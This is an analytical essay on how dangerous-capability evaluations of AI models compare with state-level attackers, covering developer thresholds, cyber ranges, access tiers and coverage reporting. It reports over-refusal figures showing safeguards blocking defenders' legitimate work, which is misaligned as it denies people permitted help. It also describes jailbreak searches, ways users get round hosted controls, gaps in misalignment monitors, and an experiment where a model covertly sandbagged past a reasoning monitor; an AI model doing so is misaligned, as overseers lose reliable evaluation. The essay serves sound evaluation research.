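Evaluators can imitate some of what a state programme has. The large token budgets in McFadyen and colleagues' experiments give an idea of what a rich attacker could buy. But a state can also spend money on things other than computing, all of which would make the strongest setup it could build more capable than the strongest one tested.

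### From one hacker to a thousand specialists

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a study from the research organisation RAND, gives a sense of the scale. It sorts cyber operations into five categories by the resources behind them:

| Operation | People | Time | Budget, up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur | 1 | Days | $1,000 |
| Opportunistic professional | 1 | Weeks | $10,000 |
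| Criminal group or insider | 10 | Months | $1 million |
| Standard operation by a leading state agency | 100 | A year | $10 million |
| Top-priority operation by one of the most capable states | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion |

The EU's code treats 20 business days as a minimum for most outside evaluations. If 20 evaluators worked full time for that long, they would put in 400 working days, or less than two years of one person's work. The fourth category amounts to 100 years of one person's work, and the fifth amounts to 3,000 if "years" means three years.

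This comparison is crude. RAND's categories describe operations such as stealing a model, and a state might assign far fewer people to eliciting a model's full capabilities. Developers also test their own models for longer than outsiders do. But the differences are so large that doubling or tripling the evaluators' time would hardly narrow them. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with perhaps several million dollars for computing, a budget that falls between RAND's third and fourth categories.

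A weapons programme can be larger still. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and then secretly expanded its own programme, which Leitenberg and Zilinskas describe in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012). Tens of thousands of people worked on it, many of them in Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as civilian. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and the government blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Western intelligence agencies had suspicions but did not grasp the programme's size until Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected to Britain in 1989.

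The Soviet case supports the fourth step of Barnett and Thiergart's argument. Professional spies looking for this kind of programme underestimated the Soviet one for more than a decade, and a company's test team has much less information than they had.

### Which attackers developers plan for

Developers have to decide whose abilities their tests should match. Anthropic has changed its answer several times:

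| Date | Change to the policy |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Elicitation should match the expected efforts of potential adversaries. This replaced fixed rules, such as spending 1% of compute on it. |
| March 2025 | A new threshold covers models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs" develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. |
| May 2025 | The security standard then in use no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders, or any insiders working for a state. |
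| July 2026 | The threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons refers to a "well-resourced team". Top-tier states appear only under automated research. |

Anthropic's October 2024 rule is close to Barnett and Thiergart's standard, but what it requires depends on who counts as a potential adversary. The July 2026 version's example of a well-resourced team is a programme with millions of dollars and support from recent PhD graduates of top universities. A model crosses the threshold if it lets such a team do work that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. Anthropic says it is focusing on teams that attackers could realistically have.

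Testing a model with a team of people who have recent doctorates is sensible, because evaluators can hire them. Such a team could also stand in for a modest state programme. But if it failed to design a weapon with the model, evaluators would learn little about what a programme with a thousand specialists and its own secret archives could do.

For models that could automate the work of top research teams, Anthropic recommends a much stricter standard, under which developers should make a strong argument that no group of users, even one backed by a top-tier state, becomes significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following such recommendations on its own. It suggests the necessary security would be roughly RAND's level 4, which RAND designed to stop most operations in the fourth category, though operations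 in the fifth might still succeed. It also says developers should adjust their security to the strongest plausible attackers, and it plans several ambitious research projects on protection against the best-resourced ones.

Other developers set their thresholds differently. In its 2025 framework, Google DeepMind tied its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to actors with low to medium resources, which leaves out the strongest states. OpenAI defines its "Critical" level for cybersecurity by what the model can do, regardless of who uses it. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention.

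Under OpenAI's approach, evaluators don't have to guess what a state can do, and one convincing demonstration is conclusive. Its weakness is that the definition requires the model to work "without human intervention", which leaves out the people who make a state dangerous. A model that gets stuck twice during an attack would not meet this part of the definition, even though a state's expert hackers could help it past both obstacles.

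Developers can check directly whether they are better than some outsiders at finding ways around a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes such a check on the filters that block requests about chemical and biological weapons. In February 2026 the company set a goal of finding ways around these filters at least as well as the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for such discoveries. In October it announced that it had met the goal, after comparing an automated system with bounties it ran on its biological weapons filters between April and September.

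This lets a company measure itself against Barnett and Thiergart's standard, at least for one kind of attacker. But the contest tested getting past filters, so it doesn't show whether Anthropic would also be better at getting dangerous work out of a model without them. A bug bounty also pays people to report what they find, whereas a state would keep it secret. Anthropic says only that the new method might later let it stay ahead of state-sponsored groups.

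### What governments can add

Government evaluators can know more about states than companies do. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is part of GCHQ, the country's signals intelligence agency. NCSC assessments combine classified intelligence with academic, industry and public sources, according to its *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*. A government can use such intelligence to design more realistic tests without telling the developer where the ideas came from.

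AISI, which is also part of the government, consults the NCSC on its simulated networks. It says it studied more than 30 advanced AI systems in roughly its first two years, and that this work covered their abilities in chemistry and biology. It can therefore compare a wider range of models than a developer that mostly tests its own.

CSIS recommends that the US government's AI testing centre work with the departments of Defense, Energy, and Health and Human Services, and with the national laboratories, to design separate tests for novices, experts, organisations and states. The tests would compare what each group can do with and without a model. National laboratories have some of the equipment and specialists that a weapons programme would need, so they would be better stand-ins than a company's test team.

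Government evaluators would still be imperfect stand-ins. Intelligence agencies can be wrong about foreign programmes, as the Soviet case shows. Treaties and laws also limit which experiments a democratic government can run, even in secret. When a government bases its conclusion on classified evidence, outsiders have to take that conclusion largely on trust.

### A range that no longer stops the best models

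Even a well-resourced evaluator can quickly run out of difficult tests, as AISI's work on hacking shows. AISI tests models on *cyber ranges*, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's 32-step range, The Last Ones. AISI reports that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

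AISI then built a much harder range, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. The work took five months, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The network follows many recommended practices for cyber defence. Earlier ranges contained a weak path for models to find, but *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that nobody deliberately planted one in this range.

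| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Constantin quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, as saying the institute had expected the range to hold for "a lot longer". The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

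The result has limits, partly because some of the test conditions made the task easier. AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) stresses that the models' cyber safeguards were off, so users of the public version should not expect the same performance. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A real company might have noticed the intrusion and stopped it.

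The range can now show only a minimum for the strongest models. In the standard model of test-taking, the chance of success P rises with ability θ. The probability of seeing 12 successes in 12 runs is

P¹²

which also keeps rising as θ rises. No level of ability is too high to fit the result, so the result rules out low abilities and sets no upper limit. It gives 95% confidence that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeds more than 78% of the time on this range. The corresponding figure for GPT-6 Astra is 76%, so the success rates can't show which of the two is better.

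A cyber range that every run solves can still measure differences in efficiency between models. The newer model needed about a third of the time and 40% of the money that the older one did. But the range can't show whether the newer model would also have broken into a network twice as well protected.

On other tests, models still score below the maximum. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results from FrontierCyber, in which models attack real software and hardware. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, success rose from 14% to 63% on the easy challenges and from 17% to 39% on the hard ones. Neither model solved any "Elite" challenge. Those challenges may show when a later model becomes more capable, but a score of zero doesn't show how close a model came to solving one.

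The successes on Zero Energy are much more informative than the failures about what a state could do. If a small team can get this result with an ordinary budget, a state with the same model and access presumably could too. At the median price, the $10 million budget of RAND's fourth category would pay for about 60,000 such runs. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures don't show that a state would also fail, because a state with better tools, its own stock of unknown flaws and experts to guide the model might have succeeded with Sol.

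### Do states need the help?

One objection is that this matters little because the attackers whom evaluators can't imitate also need AI least. A state that already has expert hackers and weapons scientists can use them directly. Barnett and Thiergart accept this to some extent for models that don't significantly exceed human abilities, since getting the most out of a model also takes effort. They make an exception for models that offer something new, save enough money, or allow attacks on a scale that human staff could not manage.

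The objection is strongest for the most advanced states and weaker for moderately advanced ones. Suppose AI raises a superpower's chance of completing some weapons project from 95% to 96%, and a lone novice's from 0% to 1%. A programme that has money and laboratories but lacks one crucial skill might go from 10% to 60%. These figures are invented, but the pattern is plausible. CSIS cites an argument by David Allison and Stephen Herzog that AI may make technical know-how less of a barrier for states that already have scientists, industry or civilian nuclear plants. Anthropic also named this kind of actor in March 2025.

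State-linked groups already seem to find AI worth using in cyber operations. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a state-linked espionage campaign had used its model Claude. Booz Allen Hamilton's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes this as the first large campaign of its kind that AI carried out almost entirely. It also says that by mid-August 2026 suspected Chinese state actors had reportedly used autonomous AI against several government organisations in an Asian country. Booz Allen is a contractor that argues for more American spending on such technology, so its broader claims deserve some caution.

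These cases are better evidence that AI saves skilled attackers work than that it lets them do things they couldn't do before. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to help hostile actors work faster, more efficiently and on a larger scale, without fundamentally changing their goals.

Reports from the autumn of 2026 fit this expectation. In June, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance had warned that advanced AI could transform cyber operations within months. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that by late September observers had not yet seen a rise in attacks comparable to the record number of software fixes. Two months later, the NCSC said it had observed a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, but it found that the attackers were exploiting no new kinds of weakness (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing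 ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

However, the agency was describing incidents that organisations had noticed, mostly attacks by people using widely available software. Careful state operations are the least likely to appear in such reports. Greater scale can also be dangerous by itself. A state with 100 expert hackers can attack only so many targets at once, but a model that did most of each expert's work would let it attack many more.

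Tests could measure how much a model helps a state's experts more easily than they could measure the state's best performance. Evaluators could record how many hours of expert work a model saves, as well as whether it can finish a job alone. They wouldn't have to match a state's whole programme to learn that a model could let one of the state's experts run ten operations instead of one.

### How long the testers' advantage lasts

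Evaluators have an important advantage over most attackers, including many states, because they can use and fine-tune helpful-only models. A state that has to use the public version might spend months trying to get answers that evaluators get at once. If this advantage is large enough, a small test team might learn more about a model than a much larger group of attackers could.

Barnett and Thiergart point out that an attacker who gets the weights is on essentially the same footing as the evaluators, so any safety argument that relies on the evaluators' special access also relies on preventing theft. Special access is the evaluators' best answer to a powerful state, but it is least dependable there because states are the attackers most capable of stealing the weights.

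Open-weight models catch up with closed ones even if nobody steals a model. The Decoder reports that AISI found open-weight models trailing the best closed ones in hacking by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months in 2025. A state can download such a model, train it on secret data and run it unobserved. The next gap could be longer, though, and AISI cautions that its comparison doesn't predict whether open models will match the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

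Evaluators with private access to a model without safeguards can get an answer to every question, but they still don't know what a foreign laboratory has already learned, or which software flaws an intelligence agency is keeping for later. Tests with unrestricted models are therefore good evidence about attackers who have to get round a company's safeguards and have few resources of their own, but much weaker evidence about an attacker that can add its own expertise and data.

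The difference in skill may also shrink if models need less expert help. Barnett and Thiergart suggested in 2024, with much uncertainty, that later models might rely less on scaffolds and special tools because developers would train them to act on their own. GPT-6.2 Astra's behaviour on Zero Energy fits that prediction, since the model repaired or built the tools it needed. If this continues, a state's expert programmers will add less to a model's cyber capabilities, and a small test team will get closer to the state's results. Evaluators will find it harder to match a state's biological work, because a model can write its own software during a test but can't give them a laboratory.

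## Can the range of uses be narrowed, and how should a report state what it left untested?

Instead of running more tests, a developer can offer fewer ways to use its model. Most of the imaginary model's 12.6 billion configurations exist because users can switch on any of 20 tools in any combination. Suppose the developer runs the model on its own computers and replaces this free choice with six approved bundles of tools, such as one for office work and one for programming. The total falls to

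10 × 5 × 6 × 8 × 5 × 6 = 72,000

If the developer also stops offering fine-tuning, the eight fine-tuning states become one and the total falls to 9,000.

| | Configurations | Minimum tests for all pairs | Cost of running everything once at $85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any set of 20 tools | 12.6 billion | 80 | $1.1 trillion |
| Six bundles | 72,000 | 80 | $6.1 million |
| Six bundles, no fine-tuning | 9,000 | 60 | $765,000 |

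The restrictions hardly reduce the number of tests needed to cover all pairs, because that number depends on the two longest lists of values. But they let a developer run every configuration on the list, which removes the need to assume that failures involve only a few factors. Five runs of each configuration would cost about $3.8 million. Adding a seventh bundle would add only 1,500 configurations, or 17%, whereas one new tool doubles the number of configurations when tools can be combined freely.

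The figure of 9,000 is still too low, because no general-purpose service can limit its users to ten prompt styles. The bundles may also be less restrictive than they look. If one includes a code runner and an open internet connection, the model may be able to write or download a tool the developer left out.

### What a hosted service can enforce

A developer that hosts a model has some control over every part of a configuration, because every request passes through its computers. Users can get around most of these controls.

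| Factor | What the service can do | How users might get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Tools and scaffold | Fix them in its own app | Connect their own software through a programming interface (API) |
| Fine-tuning | Not offer it | Train an open model on the hosted model's answers |
| Compute | Cap the tokens per account | Open more accounts |
| Prompt | Train the model to refuse, and filter requests | Find a jailbreak |
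| Actor | Check identities | Steal or borrow an account |
| Context | Limit use to systems the user may test | Lie about who owns a system |

Some restrictions remove configurations, and others only make them less likely to work. If the service has no fine-tuning option and the weights stay secret, outsiders can't retrain the model. A filter is less certain to block a use. OpenAI reports that when the biosecurity group SecureBio tested GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards on, the model refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio thought it should refuse and allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones. The answers to the other 17% may not all have been dangerous, but evaluators still have to count those requests among the possible uses.

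Developers therefore have to test the restrictions as well as the model. One part of OpenAI's automated search for jailbreaks in Astra used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours. OpenAI's searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop attacks, and the company added protections against them. Four outside companies found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI warns that a user can combine harmless-looking steps from several sessions, accounts and products, which a limit on any one account might not prevent.

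Releasing a model's weights removes all of these controls. People can run the model on their own computers, where the developer can't refuse a tool, cap the tokens or check anyone's identity. The number of possible configurations goes from 9,000 back to 12.6 billion, and the developer can't undo the release because it can't recall the copies. Someone who steals the weights escapes the controls too. Charnock and colleagues consider fine-tuning access for evaluators especially valuable when a model's users can also fine-tune it.

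### Vetted users

Developers increasingly offer different restrictions to different people. OpenAI's Daybreak programme gives approved users more help with cybersecurity. At the end of November 2026, OpenAI listed these tiers:

| Tier | Who can get it | GPT-6.2 Astra | Specialised hacking models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Ordinary users | Standard safeguards | None |
| Blue | Approved individuals and organisations | Standard safeguards | None |
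| Red | Approved organisations, with rare exceptions | Fewer refusals | GPT-5.6 Cyber, and GPT-6 Cyber with separate approval |

Blue does reduce refusals on some other models, such as GPT-6 Sol. OpenAI says individual applicants need a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key. Even approved users get standard safeguards unless Daybreak is on for the request, and they are not allowed to pass their access on to customers.

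Anthropic also divides access, offering Fable to everyone and the less restricted Mythos to vetted users. Organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026).

Vetting limits who can use the dangerous configurations but does not remove them. Evaluators still have to ask what an approved user could do with fewer safeguards, and what a thief could do with that user's account. OpenAI includes stolen trusted accounts among the threats it plans for.

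The rules for each tier can also change quickly. In September, OpenAI published results for Astra with Blue's reduced refusals. By late November, users with only Blue approval got Astra with its standard safeguards. An assessment of a tier should therefore give the date and the rules that applied then.

### The cost in usefulness

Restrictions also block legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had met high refusal rates across the leading models. Defenders often need to build a small working attack to find out whether a flaw is serious. According to OpenAI's own figures, Astra completed 2.4% of these tasks with standard safeguards and 92% with Blue's reduced refusals. For simulated attacks on authorised systems, the figures were 7.4% and 76.9%.

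Safeguards can also interfere with unrelated work. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the blogger paddo (2026) points to a footnote in Anthropic's results for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 percentage points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench because its cyber safeguards interrupted tasks that had nothing to do with hacking. Anthropic had said that the safeguards on the earlier Fable 5 triggered in under 5% of sessions and sometimes caught harmless requests.

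Fable 5 passes blocked requests to a weaker fallback model, so the product is a combination of two models, which can create new weaknesses. According to paddo, every successful attack in Anthropic's tests of the 5.1 release ran on the fallback model, so evaluators who tested only the main model would have missed them all.

If tool bundles were fixed, anyone who needed an unlisted tool would have to wait for approval or use another model, perhaps an open one that nobody monitors. Strict limits are easier to justify for the few capabilities that could cause a catastrophe than for everything a model does.

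### What a coverage statement would contain

Whatever restrictions a developer chooses, some uses will remain untested, and its report can say which. The NIST's *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* (2016) page makes a similar case for autonomous systems, where testers need to measure the input space to show that their tests adequately cover real conditions. For the restricted model, a short statement might look like this:

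| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Factors considered | Prompt style, scaffold, tool bundle, compute, and actor with context. Language and grammatical tense did not vary. |
| Values tested | 10 prompt styles, 5 scaffolds, 6 bundles, 6 budgets up to 100 million tokens, 5 kinds of actor and context |
| Combinations reached | 60 of 9,000 configurations, with all pairs of values |
| Testing budget | 5 runs of each configuration, at most $25,500 |
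| Untested actors | State programmes. Software stood in for novices. |
| When the claim lapses | A seventh bundle, fine-tuning, a larger token budget or stolen weights |

The third row needs more than one number. The five lists of values form 401 pairs and 2,470 triples. At best, 60 tests would include all the pairs, but they could include at most 600 triples (24%), because each test contains only ten. They would cover 0.7% of configurations. A developer that published only the 100% figure for pairs would mislead most readers, even though the figure would be accurate.

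If the conditions in the last row are specific, someone who reads the report a year later can check whether the claim still holds without repeating any tests.

Existing standards call for some of this information. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological dangers, combines earlier recommendations so that outsiders can judge the results. The faults it describes include publishing results only for a model with its safeguards on, and claiming that a model scores "above human average" without defining the humans' level of expertise.

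### How much access evaluators get

Outside evaluators can check a coverage statement only if the developer gives them enough access. Charnock and colleagues divide access into what evaluators can do with the model, what the developer tells them, and how long they have. They propose three levels of access and match each to one of the standards the EU code mentions for "appropriate" methods.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Standard in the EU code |
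|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Put questions to it, including helpful-only versions, and read its reasoning | Basic, such as its standing instructions and tools | At least 20 business days | Best practice |
| AL2 | Also fine-tune it and see the probability of each token | Also its settings and detailed test methods | At least 20 business days | State of the art |
| AL3 | Also inspect and change its internal workings | Also full internal test reports and details of the training data | More than 20 business days | More innovative |

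This is their interpretation, and they acknowledge that the code can be interpreted in other ways. They relied on public information, so they may have missed some of what companies already give evaluators.

Many real evaluations don't even reach the first level. Outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had about a week. Charnock and colleagues think AL2 is clearly within reach for leading companies. They found no case of outsiders getting full internal access to a closed model.

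Deeper access lets evaluators learn more from each test. At AL1 they mostly have to sample answers, and Charnock and colleagues note that sampling alone can't efficiently cover the vast range of inputs. At AL2, evaluators could use token probabilities to calculate that a model would give a particular dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts, while running far fewer. Fine-tuning also lets them test retrained versions directly.

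In the taxonomy, Charnock and colleagues list one item that comes close to a coverage statement. A developer could tell evaluators the sample size of its tests and the percentage of the "distribution" that they cover. This percentage means little unless the developer also defines the distribution.

### Two recent system cards

Developers publish much of this information in system cards, the long reports that accompany new models. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra is unusually detailed. The table compares its chapter on severe risks with the list above.

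| Item | Disclosed | Not disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Factors and values | Setups for some tests, such as web access and up to 64 sub-agents for attacks on real software | A full list of the prompts and scaffolds tried |
| Combinations | Results for ordinary and helpful-only versions on several biology tests | What share of the possible combinations the tests reached |
| Budgets | 29 hours for a first successful browser attack, and 12 more to adapt it to the official release | How many attacks of this kind OpenAI attempted |
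| Actors | The types considered for biology, from lone individuals to state programmes | Which of these types the tests could not represent |
| When results lapse | A general warning that the results are a lower bound | Specific events that would make them out of date |

The card also avoids both faults that *STREAM* describes. On a set of virology questions, for instance, OpenAI compares Astra with 36 experts and gives Astra's score with and without an adjustment for refusals.

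Some of the most useful disclosures describe gaps in testing and monitoring. OpenAI says that the UK's AISI had limited time and couldn't complete its tests of how well monitors can follow Astra when it works as an agent. OpenAI also says that its own monitor for misaligned behaviour doesn't run on one older API, and that for some requests through the newer one the monitor can send an alert but can't pause the conversation.

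The browser test deliberately left out an important configuration, in which people direct Astra's research, as they normally would. OpenAI's experts supervised Astra but were not allowed to give it ideas or steer its work, which made this a good test of what Astra can do alone. Because Astra succeeded, the omission didn't affect the conclusion that it had reached the "Critical" level. If it had failed, the test would not have shown whether an expert working with Astra could have succeeded.

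Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 identifies the safeguards that separate the two and acknowledges that the filters will block some harmless uses. Anthropic also put both configurations in one table of benchmark results, which paddo says it had not done before. Readers can compare the two scores to see how much of a result depends on the safeguards.

### Would disclosure help attackers?

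A list of untested configurations could show attackers where to look, and a shorter list would help them more. If evaluators tested 60 of 9,000 configurations and published the details, an attacker could skip those 60 and shorten the search by 0.7%. If evaluators tested 8,900, a list of the other 100 would make the search 90 times shorter.

So developers can safely publish the counts, factors and budgets in most cases, but should keep confidential a short list of remaining gaps and any known weaknesses in a filter. OpenAI did something similar when it published a summary of its report on Astra's safeguards and withheld details that attackers could use. It also shared its detailed biological scenarios with a few trusted outsiders. Charnock and colleagues suggest redacting sensitive passages, giving the riskiest reports only to evaluators with strong security, and using confidentiality agreements.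 An evaluator with the full list could then confirm that the published figures match it.

### Would coverage figures create false comfort?

A precise percentage can make weak tests look thorough. If regulators or customers rewarded high coverage, developers could raise their figures by choosing factors that are easy to vary. In Cody and colleagues' experiment with rotated digits, coverage stopped predicting errors when the researchers left out one factor.

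If a report leaves out coverage figures, readers may assume that the tests covered everything. It is better to publish several figures, list the factors that the tests did not vary, and set no pass mark for coverage. Evaluators outside the company could also choose some of the factors.

Coverage figures have a more serious weakness, because they count a configuration as tested even if the model hid what it could do. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions Astra had deliberately got wrong. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". Astra was following instructions, so the experiment is not evidence that it underperforms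 on its own. But evaluators who report coverage should also state how well they could have detected deliberate underperformance.
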